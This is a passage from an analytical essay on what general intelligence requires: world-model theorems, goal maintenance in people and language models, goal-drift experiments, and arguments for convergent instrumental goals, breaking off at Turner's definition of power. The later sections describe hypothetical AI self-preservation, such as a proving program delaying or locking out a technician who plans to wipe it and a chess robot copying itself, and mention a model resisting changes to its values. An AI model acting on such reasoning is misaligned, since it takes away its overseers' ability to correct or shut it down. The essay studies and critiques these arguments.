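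A basic goal is to reach certain states, or take a certain action in them, now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form sequences, and an agent can have a choice between sequences. For example, a robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. It can choose between two sequences, each with three sub-goals. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, which is 3 here.

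The agent is any rule that takes a goal and the history so far and produces an action. It doesn't have to be optimal. Its failure rate δ limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent: if the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 achieves it at least 60% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that if this holds for all goals up to depth n, where n is greater than 1, then anyone who can see which actions the agent chooses for which goals can work out an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

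|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an action has a given result half the time (P = 0.5) and an optimal agent (δ = 0) can handle goals up to depth 101, the error bound is √(0.5/100), or about 0.071. The estimate must then lie between about 0.43 and 0.57. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best agent (δ = 0.5), the bound rises to 0.10.

Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that succeeds only 1% as often as the best one must still contain an estimate within 0.10 of the true probability if it maintains that rate up to depth 5,001. For rare events, however, the error bound can be larger than the probability itself. With P = 0.01, depth 101 and no failures, the bound is about 0.014, so an agent could treat a one-in-a-hundred accident as impossible and still meet the conditions of the theorem.

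### Reading the model from the agent's choices

The proof works by asking the agent to choose between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot throws a ball at a basket and scores with probability P, and we want to find P by watching only the robot's decisions. We give it the goal of either turning left and then scoring at most k times in ten throws, or turning right and then scoring more than k times in ten throws. The robot can't miss on purpose, because the goal specifies the throwing action. All it can do is choose the likelier alternative at the start, and its first turn shows which one it has chosen before it throws.

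If P is 0.7, the alternatives have these chances of success:

| k | At most k scores in ten | More than k scores in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

An optimal robot turns right for every k up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. The switch at 7 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.7. An observer can reconstruct all the transition probabilities by repeating the procedure for every state, action and result.

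Ten throws give only a rough estimate of P, because the switch would come at 7 for any P between about 0.65 and 0.74. More throws narrow the range but make the goal deeper. Each throw adds two sub-goals (getting into position to throw, and the result), and the opening turn adds one, so a goal with ten throws has depth 21 and a goal with fifty has depth 101.

A robot that makes mistakes gives a less precise estimate. If δ = 0.5, it may choose the worse alternative whenever that is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. At k = 6, turning left has a 0.35 chance of success and turning right 0.65, so the robot may already turn left. At k = 7 it may still turn right. At k = 8, turning right is less than half as likely to succeed as turning left, so the robot has to turn left. The switch therefore comes at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate is still within 0.1 of the true value.

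This theorem avoids the trick that made the good regulator theorem trivial, because a robot that always turned left would do badly when k is small, and one that always turned right would do badly when k is large. The theorem also differs from older ones, such as Leonard Savage's, which show that an agent with consistent preferences behaves as if it had beliefs and desires. Those beliefs can be completely wrong about the world, whereas the probabilities that Richens and colleagues recover are the true ones, within the stated error.

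### How far the result reaches real agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. With questions of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. Deeper questions hardly reduced the error.

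Every agent failed completely at some of the goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The recovered models were still fairly accurate, because the most experienced agents did well on average. This is encouraging, since no real agent is likely to have a low failure rate for every goal. People don't, since few of us could choose well between "at most 29" and "more than 29" successes in fifty attempts at most things we do. If humans are generally intelligent, general intelligence doesn't require the competence that the theorem assumes.

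The experiment has a serious weakness, however, because the researchers had built the agents to learn an explicit model of the environment and plan with it. Although the procedure used only the agents' choices, its success shows that it can recover a model from an agent that has one. It doesn't show that an agent built on Brooks's principles, or a network trained only by reward, would acquire a model as it became more capable. For such agents, the argument depends on the theorem and on experiments on the internals of trained networks.

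Richens and colleagues prove that agents with only one-step goals don't need a model of this kind. For example, an agent might have two buttons that can light a lamp. In one world the first button lights it with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2. In another world the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1. An agent that wants the lamp on at the next step should press the first button in both worlds, and one that wants it off should press the second. Because the best choices are the same in both worlds, nobody can infer the probabilities from them. The agent has to know which button is more likely to light the lamp, but not how likely either is to do so. It needs the probabilities only when a task depends on them, as when it must choose between lighting the lamp at most five times in ten presses and lighting it more often.

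The theorem also shows only that the agent's choices encode the model. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't show the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. An agent that looked up the right first move for every goal in a table would meet the theorem's conditions, though the table would be as impossible to build as Block's table of replies, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth (the exponent grows exponentially). Using a model is an obvious compact alternative, but this is a practical argument rather than part of the proof.

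To find out whether a system uses its model, researchers have to change its internal states, as they did with the Othello network. Richens and colleagues object that this method risks circular reasoning, because responding sensibly to such changes already requires a causal model. The objection seems too strong, because the Othello researchers found by experiment that the network responded sensibly, rather than assuming that it would.

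### Random choices and hidden states

Most real systems violate two of the theorem's assumptions, that the agent never chooses at random and that it sees the whole state. Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

An agent can avoid learning by choosing at random. For the basketball goals, it could toss a coin to decide which way to turn. It would then succeed half the time whatever the value of k, and so at least half as often as the best agent, but its choices would contain no information about P. Cifuentes must therefore assume that δ is below 0.5, which the original theorem doesn't require. For an agent that does better than the coin-tosser, the observer looks for the k at which the agent's more frequent choice changes. The guarantee is weaker than before. With P = 0.5, depth 101 and δ = 0.25,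 the largest possible error is about 0.14 instead of 0.08.

The theorem also holds when states are hidden, even if every state looks the same to the agent. A blindfolded robot that wanders at random will eventually make the right throw from the right place, though it may never find out that it has achieved the goal. Because the goals have no time limit, wandering works as well as navigating. The robot needs knowledge only to choose its first turn, and for that it must still know the odds of scoring.

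Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and identifies what it depends on. If the goals concern what the agent observes and every state looks the same, all behaviour is equally successful and the agent needs to know nothing about the hidden states. A penalty for slowness might also break the result, because wandering would no longer be optimal. So the extension applies to agents that are judged by what really happened and not penalised for taking their time. Some tasks, such as proving a theorem, meet these conditions, but driving a car does not.

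Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. Instead of "at most k scores in ten", which covers a huge number of different sequences, an observer can offer the robot a choice between just two sequences, scoring on the first throw or missing several times in a row. If P is 0.3, three misses in a row have a probability of 0.34 and four have 0.24, so an optimal robot prefers three misses to one score, but one score to four misses. From those two choices alone, the observer can work out that P is between about 0.28 and 0.32. This matters for the necessity claim because a proof that relies on fewer goals covers more kinds of agent. An agent may have to know the odds even if it is good at only a small selection of the goals in the original theorem.

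### New goals and new environments

All these agents pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. General intelligence also involves coping with unfamiliar environments, which requires more knowledge. According to Richens and colleagues, an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt (2024) shows that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what.

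The difference shows up when two things change together. Suppose a machine's warning light comes on whenever the machine overheats. An agent that knows how each of its actions affects the heat and the light can plan for any goal involving them without knowing whether the heat switches on the light or the light produces the heat. The ordinary transition probabilities are compatible with both. If someone unplugs the light, the agent does need to know, because only the first hypothesis implies that the machine will keep overheating.

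Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Since the usual idea of general intelligence includes both, their theorem probably understates what a generally intelligent agent has to know. They leave open how much causal knowledge an agent needs merely to pursue many goals.

### Good predictions from a bad map

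A trained system can perform very well on an ordinary test and still have a poor model of its world. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks nearly always proposed legal turns and found working routes between junctions. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by a network's predictions, it included streets that don't exist, some passing over others at impossible angles.

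Because of the faults in the map, closing 1% of the streets reduced one network's success rate from nearly 100% to about two thirds. A network trained on random walks through the city handled detours much better, presumably because its training data covered more of the streets that a sensible driver rarely takes.

In 2025, Vafa and other colleagues found something similar with planets. They trained a network that predicted orbits accurately, then adapted it to predict the forces acting on the planets. The predicted forces didn't follow Newton's law of gravity. The network had apparently learned rules of thumb that were good enough for orbits without learning the law that explains them.

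These results don't contradict the theorems. The taxi network was reliable on ordinary journeys but not on journeys with detours, so it lacked the wide competence that the proofs assume. But the results do show that we can't infer a coherent world model from high accuracy on the kind of data a system was trained on, as people often do. They are weaker evidence about the largest commercial models, because Vafa and colleagues trained small networks on a single kind of data. Training on guidebooks, accident reports and complaints about roadworks puts more pressure on a model to represent the streets accurately.

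The bound also gives us reason to expect patchiness, because it allows large relative errors about rare events and guarantees accuracy only where the agent's competence depends on it. Even a very capable system could model common situations very well and unusual ones badly, and we might not notice until an unusual one arose.

### What the proofs leave out about goals

The theorem shows that wide competence at goals requires a world model. The converse doesn't hold, since weather-forecasting programs model the weather without having goals, and a more general predictor might do the same for more of the world. The extraction procedure also produces a world model without goals, because its output is a list of probabilities that a person could use to plan for any purpose.

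The theorem also doesn't show that the agent has goals of its own. In the set-up of Richens and colleagues, someone else gives the agent each goal as an input, and the proof doesn't cover what the agent would do without one. A world model therefore looks like the best-supported of the proposed requirements for general intelligence, but the support for it doesn't extend to the others.

If a system that only answers questions can say accurately what would happen after each possible action in a wide range of situations, it already contains the information that defines a world model, so this case hardly needs a theorem. A system that handles many unfamiliar tasks involving the consequences of actions will need such information, whether it answers questions or acts. Richens and colleagues conclude that building a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world it operates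 in.

An accurate model of the environment is also most of what a program needs to plan. Given a goal, the program can search the model for actions likely to achieve it, without further experience of the environment. To carry out a long plan, though, it also has to keep the same goal from the first step to the last.

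## Holding a goal over time

Someone who goes out to buy milk can know where the shop is and still come home without any because a friend distracted them on the way. Goal-maintenance is psychologists' term for the ability to avoid such lapses. *Goal neglect, fluid intelligence and processing speed* defines it as keeping a task's rules and instructions active in working memory, the small store of information a person can use at any moment, so that they continue to guide behaviour. A machine can maintain a goal without a working memory like ours, as long as some mechanism keeps its behaviour directed at the goal.

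People use "having a goal" to mean three things. A teenager who decides, unprompted, to become a doctor has a goal of her own. A courier who takes a stranger's parcel across the country pursues a goal that someone else gave him, whether or not he cares about the parcel. The "always climb" agent on Legg and Hutter's slide only behaves as if it had a goal. The courier needs to maintain his goal as much as the teenager does, but the slide agent doesn't need to maintain one, because its rule gives the right action at every step.

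The AI researcher Richard Ngo drew a similar line in 2020 between what an agent's designers selected it to do well and what the agent itself is trying to achieve. He then broke goal-directed agency into six traits:

| Trait | What a system with the trait does | An example that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and affects it | A physics model whose training data never mention the model |
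| Planning | Considers many sequences of actions, including long ones | A program that can only split a question into smaller questions |
| Consequentialism | Chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes | A person who keeps a promise whatever it costs |
| Scale | Takes account of effects that are far away or far in the future | A game-playing program that considers only the current game |
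| Coherence | Works as a whole towards the plan it judges best | A smoker who wants to give up and lights another cigarette |
| Flexibility | Changes its plan when circumstances change | An insect that repeats a routine after it has become pointless |

Each trait comes in degrees. Ngo thinks a calculator probably has none of them, but that a satnav has a little consequentialism because it changes the route when roads are congested. Holding a goal over time falls mostly under coherence, which people lack when their goals keep changing. A system could be strong in coherence and weak in the other traits, like a clerk who follows the same instruction for years without planning anything. Ngo suspects that training has to develop these traits, and that greater intelligence alone doesn't produce them.

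### Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

The opposite view is that a system without goals isn't intelligent. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, supports this definition. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called having a goal "the essence of intelligence" and said that anything without one is "just a behaving system".

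When Patel suggested that language models have the goal of predicting the next token, Sutton replied that this isn't a goal, because predicting tokens doesn't influence what those tokens are. But he made an exception for mathematics, where he accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof and is "in some way given that goal". This is a large exception, because developers now also reward models for solving problems in programming and other fields.

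If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, goals are necessary by definition. Sutton also argues for goals without relying on this definition. A system that keeps learning while in use needs a way to tell whether it did the right thing, and he thinks that without a goal there is no better or worse. Yet in the same interview he describes another source of feedback, in which a system checks its predictions against what happens. A weather-forecasting program can learn this way without having a goal for what the weather should be. His argument therefore shows that such learning needs feedback, but a goal is only one way to get it.

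McCarthy's definition also does not specify whose goals count. A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* pointed out that the goals needn't belong to the intelligent system, since "an intelligent servant is quite conceivable". Under this reading, the courier would qualify as intelligent even if he had no ambitions.

### Knowing the rule without following it

Experiments on people support the necessity claim better than definitions do. In *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) studied what they called goal neglect, in which people disregard part of a task even though they have understood it.

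*The effect of high-frequency rTMS over left DLPFC and fluid abilities* (Arabacı, Cakir and Parris, 2024) describes Duncan's main test. Pairs of letters or digits appear on a screen, one pair every 0.4 seconds. The instruction "watch left" or "watch right" tells participants which side to read from, and they read out the letters and ignore the digits. After ten pairs, a plus sign tells them to read from the right, or a minus sign tells them to read from the left. Some people carry on as if the sign hadn't appeared, although they can explain what it means before and after the test. Duncan found this mainly in patients with frontal-lobe damage and in people with low fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

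Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, measured the connection in 88 adults aged 19 to 65, whose IQs ranged from 76 to 139. The participants learned two tasks with five rules each, which told them which key to press for different displays of animals or shapes. Before starting, they had to answer questions about every rule correctly. Even so, the average score was 56%. In 28% of cases, a participant followed a rule correctly less than a quarter of the time, which the researchers counted as neglect. In about two thirds of those cases, the participant could still state the rule correctly at the end.

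Scores on these tasks correlated with fluid intelligence at 0.57, so differences in one account for about a third of the differences in the other. Four traditional tests of working memory, such as repeating a list of digits, correlated with fluid intelligence at between 0.35 and 0.45. The correlation for the new tasks was still 0.57 when the researchers left out the rules that participants couldn't state at the end, so forgetting can't explain it. In earlier work, Duncan's group had found that people neglect a rule more often when the instructions contain more rules, even if they know they won't need the extra rules for a while.

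Duncan and colleagues conclude that any task with several parts requires a mental "control program" that brings in each rule at the right moment. They also conclude that tests of fluid intelligence measure how well people build new control programs. *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function* describes the related proposal that people who do well on one test of self-control tend to do well on others because they are better at keeping goals active.

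Maintaining a goal therefore seems to be part of how humans reason. Someone solving a two-minute puzzle has to keep applying its rules for the full two minutes. But the correlation is far from perfect, and Arabacı and colleagues mention studies in which inattentive young adults showed more goal neglect even after the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence.

Arabacı and colleagues also tried to reduce neglect directly. They gave 26 young adults 20 minutes of magnetic stimulation over part of the left frontal lobe, and a sham version on another day. They found less neglect after the real stimulation than after the sham, after adjusting for age and reasoning ability. They tested reasoning only before the stimulation, so we can't tell whether it improved along with goal maintenance.

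### Normal scores and failed errands

Brain injuries can produce a much larger gap between the two abilities. In 1991 the neuropsychologists Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients with frontal-lobe injuries who did well on intelligence tests, where an examiner gave them each problem, but had great difficulty organising and completing a few simple errands in a shopping area.

*Binet's Error* gives Duncan's explanation for why frontal damage often leaves IQ unchanged. Many IQ tests partly measure crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has already acquired, such as vocabulary. An injury could spare this knowledge and these skills but still reduce fluid intelligence. If so, some patients with normal IQs have lost more general ability than their scores show. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Duncan concludes in a review that loss of fluid intelligence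 accounts for only some of the problems with planning and self-control that follow frontal damage.

In an intelligence test, the examiner does much of the organising by presenting one problem at a time, saying what counts as an answer and deciding when to move on. People running errands have to do this for themselves. The patients therefore show that someone can solve hard problems when somebody else supplies the structure, and still be unable to manage a long, open-ended task.

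These cases don't show that intelligence can exist without any ability to hold a goal. The patients could still stay on a test question long enough to answer it, and they had acquired their knowledge with healthy brains. It's also debatable whether they kept their general intelligence. If general intelligence means doing a very wide range of tasks well, a person who can no longer run errands has lost some of it.

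### Goal drift in language models

Experimenters can choose a language model's goal, record its every action and change its input. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models released in 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. A system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the model's input, gave the model a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the model received emails from investors and staff complaining about poor profits, and news articles praising more profitable competitors. None of these messages contained an instruction to change its goal.

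The researchers measured goal drift by comparing the model's investments under pressure with those it made without pressure. If it put 80% of its budget into low-emission companies without pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores were between 0.25 and 0.37 for the emissions goal, and between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit and the pressure was to cut emissions. An emphatic prompt, which told the model that the stated goal was its "one and only goal", reduced drift in all cases.

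A harder version required the model to make profits first, as a step towards its real goal, and switch to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of making profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones.

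The distance between the instruction and the decision explains little of the drift on its own. When Arike and colleagues replaced the whole profit-making phase with one long message that repeated a single token, the models generally drifted much less. When they restored the phase but replaced the model's own replies with random text, drift increased with the number of random replies. This suggests that models copy the pattern of whatever they seem to have been doing. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the relevant correlations weren't statistically significant.

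In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the original pressure, these models kept to the profit goal for all 30 quarters with only minor fluctuations. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted from that goal, several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the experiments.

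In some of these experiments, models could identify the correct goal but didn't fully act on it. They put new money into the right shares but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held. This resembles human goal neglect more closely than the earlier results, in which the 2024 models that drifted most also tended to name the wrong goal when asked. The cause may well be different, since nobody has shown that models and people fail for the same reason.

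Another experiment changed the goal in the system prompt from profits to emissions after 15 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. They followed the record of their past actions instead of the new goal. Training may also matter. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) finds that coding agents drift more readily in some directions than in others, and lists the model's values as a factor alongside pressure and accumulated context.

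More capable models seem to drift less overall, but with profit as the goal and the plain prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o drifted more than smaller, less capable models from the same families. A model can therefore be good at solving problems without being equally good at keeping to an instruction.

### Abilities that go unused

A system can also fail to achieve a goal because it doesn't use abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it as

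GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result the system's abilities allow − random result)

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure each one as often as it likes with an inaccurate ruler. Suppose that random choices would give a tower of 15 cm, that the model measures well enough to reach 17 cm, and that it actually reaches 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5. The researchers worked out how well each model could do by testing it separately on the parts of the task, such as estimating the height of one block.

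Most of the eight models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then went ahead after taking one. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still did worse than its abilities allowed.

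The models ranked similarly across tasks, so goal-directedness may be a fairly stable property of a model, distinct from its ability. But the evidence comes from one toy environment, and the researchers left out reasoning models because those models often made up the environment's responses. Some models may also have stopped early because their developers had trained them to be brief.

The measure makes some goal-directedness necessary by definition, because performance no better than chance scores 0 and anything better scores more. But it measures only how well behaviour serves the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues didn't measure any other goals a model might have, and Arike and colleagues make no claims about what goes on inside their agents.

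### Longer tasks and games without instructions

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but METR warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. In June, METR published an estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol that it doesn't consider robust.

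A model with a longer time horizon isn't necessarily better at holding a goal. Suppose a task has many steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing about 693. The horizon is ten times as long, but the improvement could come entirely from fewer ordinary mistakes. Time horizons are also measured by how long tasks take people, and a model may finish the same work much faster.

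Real failures don't fit this simple calculation very well. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes evidence that they cluster at particular stages of a task, and it distinguishes goal drift from a decline in accuracy. Scaffolds can contribute to drift when they compress a long transcript to save space, because compression can silently erase parts of it. Still, a model that kept drifting from its goal would be unlikely to finish work that takes a person 16 hours.

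In all these tests, somebody tells the model what to achieve. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of interactive games, has no instructions, so players have to experiment to find out what their actions do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games, but *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that the best AI system scored less than 1%.

That changed within six months. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with another that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Keeping the right information in context probably made a large difference, though we can't tell from the scores whether that information concerned the goal or the rules of the game.

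The designers of a game decide what counts as winning. A player who works this out has discovered their goal, much as someone might learn the aim of a card game by watching, but has not thereby acquired a goal of its own. ARC-AGI-3 does show that a system can pursue a specific goal that nobody has stated to it.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) uses ARC-AGI-3 to compare agents with and without a scaffold that stores a plan and makes the agent consult it. Agents with the stored plan never abandoned it, while those without it were scored as abandoning the plan at essentially every step. This difference doesn't prove that the scaffold was holding the goal, because Arjmandi scored the agents without a stored plan against the one the full system would have made, which they were never shown. The result also rests on two usable runs of one game, and none of the agents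 completed a level.

### Whose goal is it?

If a scaffold puts "minimise emissions" at the top of every prompt, the goal doesn't necessarily belong to whoever wrote the line. People get many of their goals from parents, teachers and employers, and the teenager's ambition would be no less her own if her mother had suggested it. Where a goal is stored doesn't settle whose it is either, since people often work from written lists.

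A more informative test of whether a goal is an agent's own is to withdraw it. A courier goes home if the sender cancels the delivery, but a teenager who wants to be a doctor applies to another medical school if one rejects her. An AI system that changes course as soon as someone edits its prompt is following a goal it was given, while one that carries on, or restores the original instruction, has something closer to a goal of its own.

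Qwen3-235B kept making profits after the experimenters changed its prompt, but its context still included a record of 15 profitable quarters, so it may only have been copying the pattern. It would count as having its own goal only if it kept pursuing profits after the experimenters deleted the record too. Training could produce goals that pass this stricter test. Arike and colleagues point to an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and others in which a model tried to prevent changes to its values without a prompt to do so.

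Whether the necessity claim is true depends on the kind of goal. Keeping to a given goal is necessary whenever an instruction comes well before the action that depends on it. Suppose a robot hears either "left" or "right", with equal probability, at the start of a long corridor, and has to turn that way at the other end. If its turn doesn't depend on what it heard, it will be correct half the time on average. Any robot that does better must have kept the instruction, perhaps in memory, in a file or as a chalk mark on its arm.

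A very wide range of tasks will include some like this, so maintaining a goal in this minimal sense is provably necessary. This requirement applies only to the system as a whole, not to the model inside a scaffold. The proof gives no reason to think the system must have goals of its own, and neither do the experiments on people and language models, because the experimenter set the goal in nearly all of them. A system that only answers separate questions may never have to hold even a goal it was given for longer than one reply.

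However, instructions seldom mention everything a task involves. Someone who types "book the flight" probably won't add that the traveller needs a valid passport. Even a system that keeps to the instruction perfectly has to work out what else it must achieve along the way.

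## Forming instrumental goals

Checking the traveller's passport is a task subgoal, an instrumental goal that is useful for one particular job and few others. Convergent instrumental goals help with almost any final goal. The standard examples are staying in operation and gaining money or computing power. Booking a flight and proving a theorem share hardly any steps, but a system will fail at either if someone switches it off halfway.

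The claim that general intelligence requires instrumental goals could be about task subgoals or convergent ones. Much of the worry about advanced AI rests on the argument that a system good enough at finding task subgoals will also find the convergent ones.

### From a lemma to the off switch

Suppose a program has to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. It factors n³ − n into (n − 1)n(n + 1), the product of three consecutive numbers, and sets out to prove two intermediate results, or lemmas, that the product is divisible by 2 and that it is divisible by 3. Both are true because any two consecutive numbers include an even one and any three include a multiple of 3, so the theorem follows. Proving each lemma is a subgoal, but the lemmas are only about numbers and are true whether or not the computer is running.

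Now suppose the theorem is much harder, so that the search takes three days, and a technician plans to wipe the computer tonight. The program has a 5% chance of finding a proof before the wipe and a 60% chance with the full three days. If it can only choose among steps in a proof, it will spend the evening trying lemmas as usual. It has no information about the technician and couldn't act on it if it did.

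The program can form its first subgoal about the world outside the task if it can also send emails and run commands, if its world model includes the computer it runs on, and if it ranks its options by how likely they are to lead to a finished proof. If trying another lemma leaves it with a 5% chance and persuading the technician to wait raises the chance to 60%, its next subgoal is to delay the technician. It reaches this subgoal by the same kind of comparison it used to choose lemmas, so it doesn't need a built-in wish to survive.

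Asking the technician politely would be harmless. Locking her out might work better, and the program will reject that option only if its goals or instructions give it a reason to. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) mentions an extreme version from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an agent trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, turns the planet into computers.

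### Why long tasks might require wanting

The general argument from task subgoals to convergent ones goes like this:

1. Long, unfamiliar tasks require a system to set itself subgoals.
2. In an unpredictable world, it has to find new subgoals whenever something blocks its way, so that it keeps heading for the same outcome.
3. For almost any outcome, a system has a better chance if it stays in operation, keeps its goal and has plenty of resources.
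4. A capable system will notice this.
5. It will therefore pursue those things, unless something prevents it.

A rough calculation supports the claim that long tasks require subgoals. If a proof takes 20 steps and there are 10 possible moves at each step, a blind search may have to try 10^20 sequences. If a lemma marks the halfway point, the program needs only two searches of at most 10^10 sequences each, about 5 billion times fewer in total. This assumes that the program can recognise a useful lemma, and a program that is very good at choosing the next move might not need lemmas. The rule "always climb" was enough for the agent on Legg and Hutter's slide, but no simple rule will cover a very wide range of unfamiliar tasks. Forming task subgoals therefore looks necessary in practice.

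In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (So8res, 2023) defends the claim about obstacles. He observed that AI systems at the time were poor at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and showed little sign of wanting anything. He considers these "more-or-less the same fact", though he also calls his argument vague and the point almost tautological. He uses "wanting" to mean only a pattern of behaviour, in which a system keeps steering towards the same outcome whatever obstacles it meets. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's example, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

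Soares thinks long tasks require forming instrumental goals because nobody can write out the whole plan in advance. A biologist who runs 20 experiments, each with three possible results, faces about 3.5 billion possible sequences of results. She can't prepare a response to each, so she has to work out how to get back on course after each surprise. A system with a general skill at removing obstacles might treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle.

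In the discussion of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that a system could have the ability without the wanting. A model that is good at answering "Which action would produce the most X?" may answer just as well for Y. If a person asks it about X again after every surprise, the person and model together will keep heading for X, and in that sense they "want" X. But the person can switch to Y at any time by changing the prompt. Arguments about the dangers of AI depend on a different sense of "want", in which a system has goals that people can't control or test. Christiano thought that Soares's argument slid from the first sense to the second. Another commenter pointed out that a chess program makes excellent long-term plans but does nothing to stop an opponent from tipping over the board.

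Soares's defenders replied that a system that wants whatever its prompt specifies still wants something, and that whether people can control it is a separate question. This reply concedes most of what matters here. Soares argues well that a system working alone on a long, unpredictable task must keep steering towards one outcome, but his argument doesn't show that the system will resist when someone changes that outcome. One participant predicted that AI systems would manage long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, without becoming goal-directed in general. Models have since become much better at long tasks, but this doesn't settle the disagreement, because the two sides never agreed on how to measure whether a system is still just a tool.

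### The chess robot and the tax return

The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) gave the classic argument that capable systems will protect themselves. His example was a robot built to play chess, which he thought would be dangerous unless its designers took special precautions. He later summarized the core of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). A robot that is off plays no chess, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on. Chess also takes computing power, and *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that the robot would benefit from money for chess books and tutors. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro predicted that the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" and copy itself onto other machines.

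Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives a more careful version. He considers an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future". In many situations the agent can do more for that goal if it still exists later, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to keep its present goal, since a future version with a different goal would work for something else. Bostrom argues that such an agent also has reason to seek greater intelligence, better technology and more resources, and he thinks that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise such reasons.

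He also mentions several exceptions. An agent that can copy itself may not care what happens to any particular copy, and one with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own. He dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Hardly anyone has a drive to file tax returns, but people file them to avoid trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want. An AI system could likewise resist being switched off without any urge to live, and stop resisting once staying on no longer served its goal.

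In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that some things are useful for many goals but denies that agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He writes that money would help with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. This is a good objection to the argument's last step, because an agent with several goals may refuse a means that serves only one of them.

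Thorstad mainly argues against the prediction that AI systems will pursue power to the point of catastrophe. The claim that general intelligence requires convergent instrumental goals is more modest, and the bank example doesn't refute it, because a person who refuses to rob banks usually still works for money.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner and colleagues wanted to know whether self-protection really follows from pursuing goals, or whether people who expect it are imagining human instincts in machines. They modelled the world as a finite Markov process, much as Richens and colleagues did. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. They define the power of a state s as

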